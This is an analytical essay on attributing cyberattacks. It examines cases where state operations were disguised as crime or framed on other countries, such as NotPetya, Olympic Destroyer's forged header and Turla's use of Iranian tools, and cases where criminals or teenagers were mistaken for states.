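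In June 2015 the security firm FireEye reported that the CyberCaliphate website was in the same block of internet addresses as servers of APT28, a Russian group, and used the same domain registrar. This was fairly weak evidence on its own. Trend Micro had also seen signs of the Russian group at TV5Monde, but thought spies and jihadist sympathisers might have broken in separately. It considered a noisy false flag somewhat out of character for APT28, which had until then been known mainly for quiet espionage.

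The press was reporting a Russian suspect two months after the sabotage of TV5Monde, but the French government took ten years to attribute the attack publicly. On 29 April 2025, its foreign ministry attributed APT28's operations, including the TV5Monde attack, to Russia's GRU.

### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017 and reached about 150 countries within days. It encrypted files, demanded $300 in bitcoin, and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Police and journalists treated it as extortion on an unusual scale, though no authority named a culprit at first.

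The extortion was badly organised. A bug in the program directed all victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers could not easily tell who had paid. By August they had collected only about $140,000.

On the third day of the attack, Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with a tool of Lazarus, the North Korean group later blamed too hastily for Ryuk. A week later the security firm Symantec called a link to Lazarus highly likely because it had found more shared tools and servers, but said the attack looked more like ordinary cybercrime than a state campaign. The British security minister named North Korea in October, and the White House followed in December, seven months after the attack. In September 2018 US prosecutors unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, based partly on email accounts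 that connected WannaCry to the Sony attack and to a theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

WannaCry may have been a real extortion attempt rather than a disguise. North Korean hackers steal for their government, and releasing the program before it was ready would explain its faulty payment system. Those who called it extortion may have been right about the motive but did not know that the attackers worked for a state.

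NotPetya is a much clearer case of a state operation that first looked like crime. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and on 27 June 2017 it spread from there to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The program demanded $300 and resembled an existing ransomware called Petya, so most early accounts described it as a new version of that. Some Ukrainian officials blamed Russia from the first day, but they had often blamed Russia before, usually with reason, and outsiders could not tell what evidence they had.

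NotPetya's victims had to email proof of payment to a single address, which its German provider closed within hours. A day after the outbreak, researchers at Kaspersky and the independent analyst Matthieu Suiche found that the attackers could not have unlocked the disks anyway. In real ransomware, the identification number on a victim's screen lets the attacker work out the decryption key, but NotPetya's number was random.

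The attackers kept up the pretence for a while. In early July somebody emptied the bitcoin account, offered a key for 100 bitcoin, and showed journalists that it could decrypt a sample file. So the person had probably been involved in the attack, and some individual files could in principle be recovered. But the key could not repair a computer whose startup records the program had destroyed.

Analysts saw within a day that NotPetya was not a normal ransom attack. On 30 June 2017, ESET connected it with earlier attacks on Ukraine, and Ukraine's security service formally accused Russia the next day. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, seven and a half months after the attack. Insurers later cited that finding when they refused to pay victims. In October 2020, the United States indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, better known as Sandworm.

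### WhisperGate, 2022

The WhisperGate operation looked like both activism and crime. On the night of 13 January 2022, attackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian government websites with threats, posing as Polish activists. On 15 January Microsoft described a program it had found on Ukrainian computers, which displayed a demand for $10,000 in bitcoin.

Microsoft already doubted that the ransom demand was genuine. The program overwrote the part of the disk that starts the computer and could not restore it, and a second program overwrote the victim's files. Every victim saw the same sum and bitcoin address, whereas criminal gangs usually adjust the sum and give each victim an identifier. Microsoft did not name a culprit and said it had found no notable overlap with groups it knew.

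That day, Serhiy Demedyuk, a senior Ukrainian security official, told Reuters that Ukraine's preliminary view was that UNC1151, a group linked to Belarusian intelligence, had defaced the websites as cover for something more destructive. He also thought the destructive program resembled one from a group tied to Russian intelligence. The next day, Ukraine's digital ministry said that all the evidence pointed to Russia.

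In May 2022 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that Russian military intelligence (the GRU) was almost certainly involved in both the defacements and WhisperGate. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the security firm Mandiant each tracked the attackers under a different name. In June 2023 Microsoft linked its group, Cadet Blizzard, to the GRU but said it was separate from Sandworm. The fake ransom demand had deceived specialists for two days at most, but American prosecutors did not publicly identify the GRU unit responsible as Unit 29155 until September 2024.

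### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by the Indian group Tata, shut down its computers on 31 August 2025 after discovering an attack. Production stopped for five weeks. By one estimate, the attack cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, making it the country's most expensive cyber incident (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*).

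Within days, a collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters said on the messaging service Telegram that it had carried out the attack on JLR. Its name combines those of three criminal groups. One of them, Scattered Spider, was suspected of attacking Marks & Spencer and other British retailers that spring. Autto's *Hackers who hit M&S claim responsibility for JLR cyber attack* (2025) repeated a newspaper report that the members were probably teenagers from English-speaking countries. JLR would not comment on the claim.

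The government did not endorse this attribution either. On 9 September, MPs pressed the business minister, Chris Bryant, on whether the attack came from overseas, and he replied, "I am not going to prejudge the investigation" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AJ Bell's *Minister cannot say if Jaguar Land Rover cyber hit was state-sponsored* reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that a state was responsible. The first attribution therefore consisted of the hackers' own boast and the press coverage of it. Even so, Leiserson described it ten months later as the conventional wisdom.

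In October *The Telegraph* reported that investigators were considering Russia as a suspect. According to OODA Loop's *Russia is a new suspect in Jaguar Land Rover attack*, investigators were then asking whether the Kremlin had directed the attack, and the collective was still the presumed perpetrator. Cyber Daily reported that a spokesperson for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, cautioned against speculation.

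The *New York Times* rejected the collective's claim outright on 26 June 2026. Its article, syndicated in The Star as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), relies on five unnamed people familiar with the investigation. Not all of them confirmed every part of it.

| Claim | Unnamed people behind it |
|---|---|
| A group of Russian hackers carried out the attack | Five |
| British and American specialists found that the method and motive differed from the collective's | Four |
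| Microsoft was already tracking the Russian group and told JLR who had broken in | Four |
| JLR did not know who it was until that warning, in the days after the attack | Three |
| The Russians were in the network before JLR tightened its security in summer 2025 | Three |
| The ransomware was unlike anything some of the researchers had seen | Two |
| The Kremlin ordered or approved the attack | None; the authorities were still trying to find out |

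The five sources do not amount to five independent confirmations if most of them learned the culprit's identity from Microsoft. The article does not say how much the police and other firms established for themselves, and it does not name the Russian group. Nobody has published the ransomware or a list of servers, so other researchers cannot make the kind of comparison that corrected the Ryuk attribution. Microsoft, JLR and the FBI declined to comment. The Kremlin's spokesperson, Dmitry Peskov, said "we don't know anything about this."

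The best on-the-record evidence concerns the collective's methods. Scattered Spider usually gets in by deceiving people, such as by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee, and many reports assumed that this had happened at JLR. Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief during the attack, told Muncaster's magazine that it involved no such deception. The *New York Times* sources likewise described hackers who exploited flaws in ageing equipment. Shrestha did not say who the attackers were, though, and evidence that the collective was not involved does not by itself show that Russians were.

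The collective may have had some reason to expect people to believe it. In June 2025 a Jordanian hacker known as Rey, who sold access to companies' networks, had published an internal JLR address. The journalist Brian Krebs later identified Rey as an administrator of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. If Krebs is right, somebody in the collective had been inside JLR's network or had dealt with somebody who had. The Russians were in the network at about the same time, apparently by coincidence, so proof that a group had access is weak proof that it did the damage.

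#### The missing ransom demand

Much of the public argument for state involvement is based on the attackers not asking for money. "There was no ransom demand," the former armed forces minister Al Carns said in The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). "They just wanted to see if they could do it." Pete Chronis, a former security chief at Paramount, concluded that this was closer to sabotage than to crime.

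But according to the New York Times, the attackers had warned JLR not to involve the British authorities and promised to make contact within 72 hours. JLR brought in the authorities anyway and shut down its systems, and the attackers eventually lost their access. Shrestha said the team never contacted the attackers. Ransomware gangs often name a price only after the victim opens negotiations, so a gang might have left much the same record if its victim had refused to talk and then locked it out.

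Leiserson makes a better version of the argument. A gang that had shut down JLR's factories, in a case getting national attention, would have had strong reason to increase the pressure by demanding a ransom publicly, and apparently nobody did. Leiserson also thinks the unusual secrecy about how the intruders got in suggests an intelligence matter. That is less persuasive, since the police also keep quiet during criminal investigations.

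The other signs are ambiguous as well. The attack came just before a launch of new cars, when a saboteur could do the most harm, but an extortionist would choose the same week. One expert called the ransomware's encryption "mind-blowing", and the *New York Times* reported that such sophistication is more typical of states. But a saboteur has little use for elaborate encryption, which is most useful to an attacker who hopes to sell the decryption key. NotPetya and WhisperGate, for example, destroyed data.

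#### What is official

No government has publicly attributed the attack to anyone. The National Crime Agency told the *New York Times* that criminals in Russia carry out some of the most prominent attacks on Britain and that some of them have links to the Russian state, but it declined to discuss the JLR investigation.

On Healey's scale of state responsibility, the evidence in the June article supports a finding of toleration at most, and only if Russian officials knew about the group. Several people quickly went further. Muncaster's report opens by claiming that "Russia was behind" the breach, then explains that the *New York Times* had not explicitly linked it to the Russian government. The Labour MP Graeme Downie, who had spent months asking ministers to publish more, took the article as a sign that Britain was "already in a conflict with Russia", UK Defence Journal reported. Leiserson,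 who was more careful, considered Russian perpetrators very likely but was less sure of their connection to the state.

The strongest statement by a named politician came to light in October 2026. pressorg24's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in *The Telegraph*, reports that Carns told an event at the think tank Chatham House in July that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was known to be state-sponsored. Carns then explained that this was based not on an official defence ministry assessment but on the reasoning that hackers could hardly have done something so large without the knowledge of the state they worked from. This is an argument that Moscow probably knew about the attack, which falls well short of showing that Moscow sponsored it. The British government had still not named a culprit by then, citing the continuing investigation.

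If the unnamed sources are right, JLR had the correct attribution within days while the public had the wrong one for almost ten months, so the early error was mainly in what was published. If they are wrong, the attack has been misattributed twice, the second time by more reputable sources.

### Chinese groups and ransomware

Several Chinese espionage groups have also deployed ransomware. In June 2022 the security firm Secureworks described a group it called Bronze Starlight, which had used at least five ransomware brands in about a year and dropped each after a handful of victims. A criminal gang would normally keep a brand going, because victims are more likely to pay a gang known to hand over the decryption key. About three quarters of the victims were also of likely interest to Chinese intelligence. Secureworks suspected that the group used ransomware to destroy evidence of spying and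 distract investigators.

In *ChamelGang & Friends* (2024), the firms SentinelOne and Recorded Future linked another suspected Chinese espionage group to 2022 ransomware attacks on the Brazilian presidency and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a leading Indian public hospital. They warned that in such cases police investigate the extortion while intelligence agencies look for spies, so neither may see the whole incident.

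Espionage tools can also turn up in a ransom attack because a spy wants extra money. In late 2024, an attacker used a set of tools previously seen only in Chinese espionage to break into a South Asian software company, then deployed the RA World ransomware. The attacker demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days. Symantec considered whether the ransomware was a cover for spying but found this unconvincing, because the target had no obvious intelligence value, the attacker had done little to hide the link to earlier spying, and the attacker seemed to want the money. It concluded that the attacker, perhaps one person, was probably using an employer's tools to make money on the side.

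APT41, a Chinese group, is a precedent for this. It spied on governments and companies and also stole virtual currency from video-game makers. FireEye found in 2019 that the group mostly spied during Chinese working hours, while its attacks on game companies more often ran late into the night. Bronze Starlight's motive remains unclear, since a group might use ransomware as cover and also keep whatever the victims pay.

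### Signs of disguise in the first week

Some of the clues that distinguished disguised state operations from ordinary crime were available almost immediately, at least to people who had a copy of the program. Each of these clues also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | When investigators could see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cannot restore the data | NotPetya: after one day. WhisperGate: within two days | Criminals write faulty software too |
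| Nobody presses for payment | JLR: only after weeks of silence | The victim may have refused contact |
| The attack exceeds the claimed group's skill or departs from its methods | TV5Monde: in outline, the first night. JLR: quickly, according to unnamed sources | Groups learn, recruit and buy access |
| Victims are concentrated in a rival country | NotPetya and WhisperGate: at once | Criminals attack those countries as well |
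| Code or servers match a state's earlier operations | WannaCry and NotPetya: three days. TV5Monde: two months | Tools spread, and state hackers moonlight |
| The attacker bargains seriously (a sign of real crime) | RA World: during the extortion | Some states also steal for revenue |

Faulty recovery is the most useful of these early signs because anyone with a sample can test it, but its value depends on how common disguised attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of ransomware attacks are state sabotage, and that recovery is impossible in 60% of those and, because of bugs, in 5% of criminal attacks. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12. Finding that recovery is impossible therefore raises the odds of sabotage from 2:98 to 24:98, a probability of only about 20%.

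In Ukraine in January 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, a reasonable analyst might have started at 30% instead, and the same finding would have raised the probability to about 84%. But the finding would have been equally strong evidence for Sandworm, Unit 29155 and a Belarusian group, because each could have had a reason to leave a fake ransom note.

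## Planted clues and borrowed infrastructure

A state can use a ransom note or an activist slogan to make its intrusion look like the work of unidentified criminals or activists. Some attackers instead leave evidence that implicates a particular government or a known hacking group. They can imitate the group's traces, for instance by copying its code, or break into servers the group runs and work from there. In the second case, the misleading evidence may be only a by-product.

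Suppose a thief wants the Danish wind-turbine firm to blame actor X, the group that has stolen turbine designs before. The thief could copy some of X's code into a new program, but an analyst may notice that the copied part doesn't fit the rest. Taking over one of X's servers leaves no forgery to notice, because the server and the malware on it really do belong to X. X may even have broken into the firm first. Investigators could therefore get every technical fact right and still be wrong about who has the designs.

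### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a file-deleting program spread through the computers of the organisers and one of their IT suppliers. Reporters lost their Wi-Fi, and the Games' website went down, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers called the program Olympic Destroyer.

Within days, researchers had linked the malware to three countries. The security firm Intezer found code in common with two Chinese groups, APT3 and APT10. Others noticed that it resembled the file-deleting programs of Lazarus, the North Korean group. CrowdStrike saw similarities to ransomware that Russian hackers had used, as the journalist Andy Greenberg recounted in a 2020 interview on the podcast Darknet Diaries. On 26 February, Talos, the research arm of the American technology company Cisco, reviewed the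 main similarities and found none conclusive.

| Similarity | Suspect | Why it proved little |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes only the beginning of large files, as a Lazarus program did | North Korea | A published report had described the Lazarus program |
| Shares 18.5% of its code with an APT3 password-stealing tool | China | The APT3 tool is based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| Creates encryption keys with a function known only from APT10 | China | Intezer could check only the samples it had |
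| Steals passwords and spreads much as NotPetya did | Russia | Both used Mimikatz and ordinary Windows functions |

Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* had warned five days after the attack that an analyst who accepted weak enough similarities could make a coherent case against any of the three countries. It suggested that someone might have mixed the traces on purpose. The country responsible was among the three, but analysts had no good way to identify it from the code.

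Planted clues can also make genuine ones look suspicious. Talos found unused fragments in the program that matched a public version of EternalBlue, an attack technique used in NotPetya. Talos thought the program's author had probably left them to mislead analysts, although they might have been remnants of an abandoned feature. US prosecutors later charged the same Russian unit with both attacks, so the fragments may have been genuine evidence that analysts had good reason to distrust.

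### The forged header

On 13 February Kaspersky found what looked like much better evidence against North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a short header that records which tools built them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-deleting component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which would normally mean that the same programmers had built both. Kaspersky thought this was too good to be true and held back from blaming anyone.

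One of its researchers, Igor Soumenkov, then compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe, and Kaspersky published the results in March on its research blog, Securelist. The header listed Visual Studio 6, programming tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

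Kaspersky also found a second version of the component, which someone in France had uploaded to a file-scanning website on the day of the attack. This version had a genuine header and lacked the original's one-hour delay before shutting down the computer. Its timestamp was from shortly after the attackers had struck hotels in Pyeongchang. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had built this version in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. This is plausible, though attackers can fake timestamps too.

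Kaspersky is a Russian company, and it was clearing North Korea of an attack that American officials had by then blamed on Russia. But anyone with the sample could check Kaspersky's claim of forgery by repeating the comparison.

The forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus and made the group a much less likely culprit, since few attackers would frame themselves. But a group that expected researchers to detect the forgery could in principle have planted it as a double bluff. Soumenkov therefore went slightly too far when he told a conference that he was 100% confident that Lazarus was not responsible, as Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* reports.

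The forgery also did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* notes that the attackers used a hosting company and a privacy service that Sofacy, another name for the Russian group APT28, had used before. Both were commercial services open to anyone, so the overlap was weak evidence, and it pointed to the right intelligence agency but apparently to the wrong unit.

### From phishing emails to Unit 74455

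American intelligence agencies seem to have identified the attacker by late February. South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reported that anonymous officials said the GRU had gained access to as many as 300 Olympic computers and had used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. Outside experts said it was still unclear whether this access had caused the disruption at the ceremony.

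The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018) that nobody could check the claim, because the evidence was classified. He also doubted the suggested motive, revenge for the ban on Russia's team over doping. He thought that if the Russians were trying to incriminate North Korea, they were more likely to be stirring up trouble between the two Koreas and the United States.

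Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, found evidence pointing to Russia without relying on secret intelligence. He set aside the destructive program and examined the infected Word documents that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets from November 2017. These resembled a small number of other documents, some of which targeted Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists. This link made North Korea and China less likely culprits.

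Matonis then looked up every internet address that the documents' control servers had used, and the other domain names that had used those addresses. After a few steps, he recognised a domain from an FBI alert about the hackers who had targeted American state election boards in 2016. In July 2018 US prosecutors attributed the election intrusions to the GRU's Unit 74455.

The shared domain was weaker evidence than the "smoking gun" the podcast's host called it, because unrelated customers can use the same address at different times. The documents were also evidence about who had sent the emails, and only indirectly about who had released the destructive program. But coincidence would not easily explain both the domain and the Ukrainian targets, and someone framing Russia would have had to prepare both well in advance.

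The official attribution came on 19 October 2020, 32 months after the attack. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names six officers of Unit 74455, better known as Sandworm, and accuses two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. According to the indictment, the attackers studied Lazarus's malware in the months before the Games so they could mimic it. Shortly after releasing their own program, they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage. The department also gave the doping ban as the motive, contrary to Schneier's guess.

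A court is unlikely to test these accusations while the officers remain in Russia. The UK government published its own finding the same day. *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) puts the probability that Unit 74455 was responsible at 95% or more, and says the unit's hackers had posed as Chinese as well as North Korean.

### Turla in other groups' networks

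Turla, the Russian espionage group that uses the Snake malware, has repeatedly operated through other spies' systems. The US government attributes Turla to the FSB's Centre 16, which Britain and EU states blamed for the December 2025 attack in Poland.

In November 2017 Britain's NCSC described two tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as "used by the Turla group" (*Turla group using Neuron and Nautilus tools alongside Snake malware*, 2017). Two years later NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), which the American NSA helped produce, concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian and that their owners had almost certainly not known Turla was using them.

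The 2017 wording was accurate because it described who used the tools, not who wrote them. But a defender who treated Neuron as a sign of Turla would have blamed Russia for some Iranian intrusions, and one who recognised it as Iranian would have blamed Iran for some of Turla's. Computer Weekly reported that Turla's attacks appeared to come from Iran, and that British and American agencies needed a two-year investigation to show otherwise.

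The order of events helped investigators separate the two groups. On some computers, the tool had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and one of Turla's servers connected to the tool only later. A log recovered from one victim also showed Turla searching more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian back door, a hidden way into a computer. A partner of the Iranians would presumably have known where the back doors were, so the search suggested Turla was acting alone.

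Turla had also broken into the Iranians' systems and obtained lists of victims, passwords and the code needed to build the Iranian tools itself. After that, an analyst who found a new copy of Neuron could no longer assume that an Iranian had made it.

Turla later did much the same to a Pakistan-based espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156. Lumen, an American telecommunications company, found that Turla had broken into 33 of the group's control servers, starting in December 2022. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used these servers to reach the Afghan foreign ministry and intelligence agency. In August 2024, Turla took over a back door that the Pakistani group had installed in March. An investigator who attributed that break-in to the Pakistani group would have been right but missed the Russians who came in afterwards.

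In India, Turla mostly targeted the servers where the Pakistani group kept files stolen from military and defence institutions, rather than the victims' own computers. Microsoft suggested the difference might be due to Russian politics, a division of labour within the FSB, or gaps in what Microsoft could see. If Turla only copied files that the Pakistani group had already stolen, the Indian institutions would have found no trace of Turla on their own networks.

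Microsoft found that Turla had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years. One of them was based in Kazakhstan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage*. Western agencies may do something similar. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) refers to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor. GCHQ declined to comment to Reuters on Western operations.

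Whether Turla meant to frame anyone is less clear than in the Olympic case. Microsoft thinks Turla borrows from other groups purely to spy, because borrowing gets it into useful networks with little effort. But Turla also gave some files names like those the Pakistani group used and loaded them the same way, which Microsoft thought might be an attempt to pass as that group.

### Whether false flags defeat attribution

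After the Olympic attack, Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible". He expected security firms to make many mistakes and lose the public's trust if false flags continued. Talos worried that a government could answer a correct accusation by citing a researcher's earlier, mistaken attribution.

The Olympic case is evidence against Kamluk's prediction. The GRU's hackers spent months preparing their imitation of Lazarus and still left a header that did not match the program. They also apparently forgot to include the forgery in one version, and their infected documents connected to control servers that an analyst could link to earlier Russian operations. A convincing imitation would have had to cover the code, servers, emails and choice of targets for the whole operation, without such mistakes.

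A forger also has to guess how closely investigators will look. They may never find a well-hidden clue, but one that is easy to find can make them suspicious, as the matching header did at Kaspersky.

But the effort that imitation takes does little to prevent borrowing. Turla did not have to write convincing Iranian malware, because it could take real Iranian malware. Microsoft notes that borrowing has drawbacks. The other group's victims may not be the ones Turla wants, and if that group is careless, a security alert about its tools may also expose Turla.

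The more serious problem is that the known false flags are the ones that failed. A completely successful one would look like an ordinary, correct attribution to the wrong country. Suppose investigators have exposed ten attempts to frame another state. They have missed about one if they catch nine out of ten such attempts, and 90 if they catch one in ten. The ten exposed cases would look much the same either way, so investigators cannot tell from them which figure is closer to the truth.

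Investigators do uncover some deceptions, such as Turla's use of Iranian tools, after they have misled people for a time. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on somebody continuing to investigate after an explanation already seems to fit. Lumen's discovery, for example, grew out of what *Sheep Dipped* (Adamitis, 2025) describes as a routine investigation of an attack on a power company. That investigation went on for years.

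A false flag can also succeed without convincing anyone, if the doubt it creates delays a response. How much the GRU gained this way from Olympic Destroyer is unclear. American officials were privately blaming the GRU within about two weeks, so uncertainty about the culprit does not easily explain why the official accusation took 32 months.

Kamluk's claim is therefore too strong for attribution in general, but it is reasonable for early attributions based only on malware, because the chance that an attacker copied the code weakens a match even when nobody can prove a forgery. Analysts should be most careful when a capable state had a motive for the attack and would also benefit if another country were blamed.

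The hardest evidence to forge, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports or records of who wrote which part of a program, comes from inside the attackers' organisation. To fake it, a forger would have to deceive an intelligence service that was already watching the real culprits. Greenberg supposed that the detail in the Olympic indictment came from American or allied agencies that had hacked the attackers. Agencies may have such evidence early but seldom publish it, and prosecutors need time to turn it into charges. The prosecutors in the Olympic case also had help from Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments.

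Old records held by outsiders are also difficult to forge. An attacker who can copy a program cannot easily change a telecommunications company's record of which servers exchanged data last year. This kind of evidence takes time to gather because investigators must first learn which servers to look up, and the victim rarely holds the records. Lumen could see traffic passing from the Pakistani group's servers to known Turla servers, which showed that the Russians had come in through the Pakistani group. A victim in Kabul could have seen its own computers connecting to both groups' servers, but not the traffic between those servers.

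## Criminals and individuals mistaken for states

The hackers behind Olympic Destroyer spent months trying to make investigators suspect the wrong government. Investigators have also suspected governments of attacks by teenagers and thieves who had planted no false clues pointing to one. They usually reasoned that the attack was too skilful, too well timed or aimed at too important a target to be the work of anyone but a state.

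Suppose the thief broke into the Danish wind-turbine firm through a previously unknown flaw, on the weekend after Denmark expelled a foreign diplomat. An intrusion by that diplomat's government might well look like this, but investigators need to know how often other people's intrusions look the same before they blame it. Some freelancers are very skilled, criminals target important companies because those companies can pay, and some diplomatic quarrel is going on in most weeks.

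### Break-ins during a crisis

In February 1998, intruders got into at least 11 unclassified US military systems, a case known as Solar Sunrise. The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf and threatening air strikes on Iraq, which had kept UN weapons inspectors out of several sites. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials suspected Iraq because of the timing, the systematic choice of military targets, and the intruders' route through Emirnet. Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates, was one of Iraq's few gateways to the internet. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

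On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two California teenagers. According to an FBI document published by the National Security Archive, both confessed and told the agents about an accomplice in Israel. When investigators asked one of the Californians why he had done it, he answered, "It's the power, dude." The accomplice in Israel, who had been guiding them, was also a teenager.

The evidence for Iraq was weak. The trail also ran through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, and the Emirati provider stood out mainly because officials already had Iraq in mind. The suspicion lasted about three weeks at most and never became a formal accusation. Hamre said in March that officials had decided after about a week that it was "probably hackers", but that the foreign connections kept them from being sure (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). He said this after the confessions, so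 hindsight may have made the officials' early doubts about Iraq seem stronger than they were.

The suspicion in the JPMorgan case was public from the start. On 27 August 2014, Bloomberg reported that Russian hackers had stolen data from JPMorgan Chase and at least one other bank, and that the FBI was investigating the theft as possible retaliation for American sanctions. The story cited two people familiar with the investigation, and the blogger Dissent (2014) excerpted it in *FBI Said to Examine Whether Russia Tied to JPMorgan Hacking*. A day later, ATM Marketplace's *Russian hackers steal massive amounts of customer data from US banks* (2014) called the attack "apparently" retaliation, citing its timing and the fact that nobody had used the stolen data for fraud.

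Some contrary evidence was available from the beginning. The Daily Beast reported that experts thought the hackers were too capable to be average criminals but had left enough of a trail to suggest the Russian government wasn't involved. About eight weeks after the first story, FBI and Secret Service officials ruled out the Russian government, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Investigators Rule Out Russian Cyberattack on Chase Bank* (2014).

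Fortune (2015) reported that in November 2015 prosecutors charged three men with running hacking and fraud schemes that had made hundreds of millions of dollars. The hacker, Andrei Tyurin, was a Russian who pleaded guilty in 2019, so the first reports were right about his nationality. According to the U.S. Secret Service, he worked at the direction of Gery Shalon, one of the three, whose schemes included inflating stock prices. This may explain why nobody had seen any fraud, since a list of bank customers would help someone promote a stock, while draining the customers' accounts would have drawn attention. Tyurin had also been breaking into financial companies since about 2012, well before the sanctions, so he needed no political reason to attack another one in 2014.

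### An advanced tool and a large outage

The Bachosens malware was so advanced that analysts at Symantec first thought a state had made it. Their lead investigator, Jon DiMaggio, took weeks to work out that he was tracking a single criminal, Fortune (2017) reported.

Symantec's *Bachosens* describes a man it calls Igor, who broke into an international airline and a Chinese car-technology company. He probably got in by sending emails tailored to their recipients, a method Symantec considered typical of states. He stole car diagnostic software from the Chinese company and sold it for a few hundred dollars, when it retailed for about $1,100.

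Igor had been careless in other ways. He did nothing to hide what his malware's keylogger did, and one sample came packaged with an online game, according to SecurityWeek. Text in the malware and domain registrations led the researchers to Tiraspol, in the breakaway Moldovan region of Transnistria, and to a man apparently connected to a car-parts shop. Carelessness alone would not have ruled out a state, since the GRU's hackers forgot to forge a header in one version of Olympic Destroyer. The car software is better evidence against a state, because an intelligence service has little reason to resell it at a discount.

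The Dyn outage looked like a state's work because of its size. On 21 October 2016, a flood of traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a New Hampshire company that helped computers find websites by name, and many well-known sites became unreachable. The US presidential election was less than three weeks away, and some people feared that a state was rehearsing an attack on the internet itself, though this was speculation more than attribution.

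According to the Justice Department, a minor and several others wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period, and disrupted Dyn in the process. That goal did not require them to care about the election or most of the websites they took down. Engadget's *DOJ announces guilty plea for 2016 cyberattack that broke the internet* reports that one of them pleaded guilty more than four years after the outage.

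The attackers used a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as internet-connected cameras, that they had built with a variant of a program called Mirai. Three other young men, aged 20 and 21, wrote Mirai and pleaded guilty in December 2017. According to the Justice Department, their involvement with the original Mirai ended in the fall of 2016, when one of them, Paras Jha, posted its source code on a criminal forum. After that, finding Mirai code in an attack no longer showed who was behind it, much as finding Hermes code did not show who was running Ryuk.

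### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between pharmacies, doctors and insurers. On 21 February 2024 it disconnected its systems because of an attack. Pharmacies across the United States had trouble processing prescriptions, and military clinics went back to filling them by hand.

The next afternoon, UnitedHealth blamed the intrusion on "a suspected nation-state associated cyber security threat actor" in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), gave no confidence level. UnitedHealth also did not name the state or present any evidence, as SC Media's *Change Healthcare attack linked to state-backed threat actors* pointed out. The word "suspected" was the only sign of uncertainty, and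 the headline of SecurityWeek's *State-Sponsored Group Blamed for Change Healthcare Breach* omitted it.

The attribution lasted less than a week.

| Date (2024) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February | UnitedHealth names a suspected state-linked attacker |
| 26 February | Reuters reports that the ransomware gang BlackCat, also called ALPHV, was responsible |
| 28 February | BlackCat claims the attack on its leak site, then deletes the post. UnitedHealth's annual report blames "cybercrime threat actors" |
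| 29 February | UnitedHealth says the attacker "has represented itself to us as ALPHV/Blackcat" |
| 8 March | UnitedHealth amends its original filing |

CRN's *UnitedHealth Confirms Cybercrime Was Motive In Change Healthcare Cyberattack* gives most of these dates. BlackCat was a Russian-speaking gang that researchers had not linked to any government, according to The Record's *Change Healthcare confirms Blackcat/AlphV behind ransomware attack*. In the amended filing, which it described as an update, the company said that "cybercrime threat actors" had gained access to Change's systems, and did not mention that it had suspected anyone else.

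#### Who the intruder was

BlackCat ran ransomware as a service, in which a gang supplies the software and freelancers, known as affiliates, break into networks with it. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that BlackCat's affiliates earned 60 to 90 percent of each ransom. So the gang's name identified the software's supplier, not the person who had entered Change's network.

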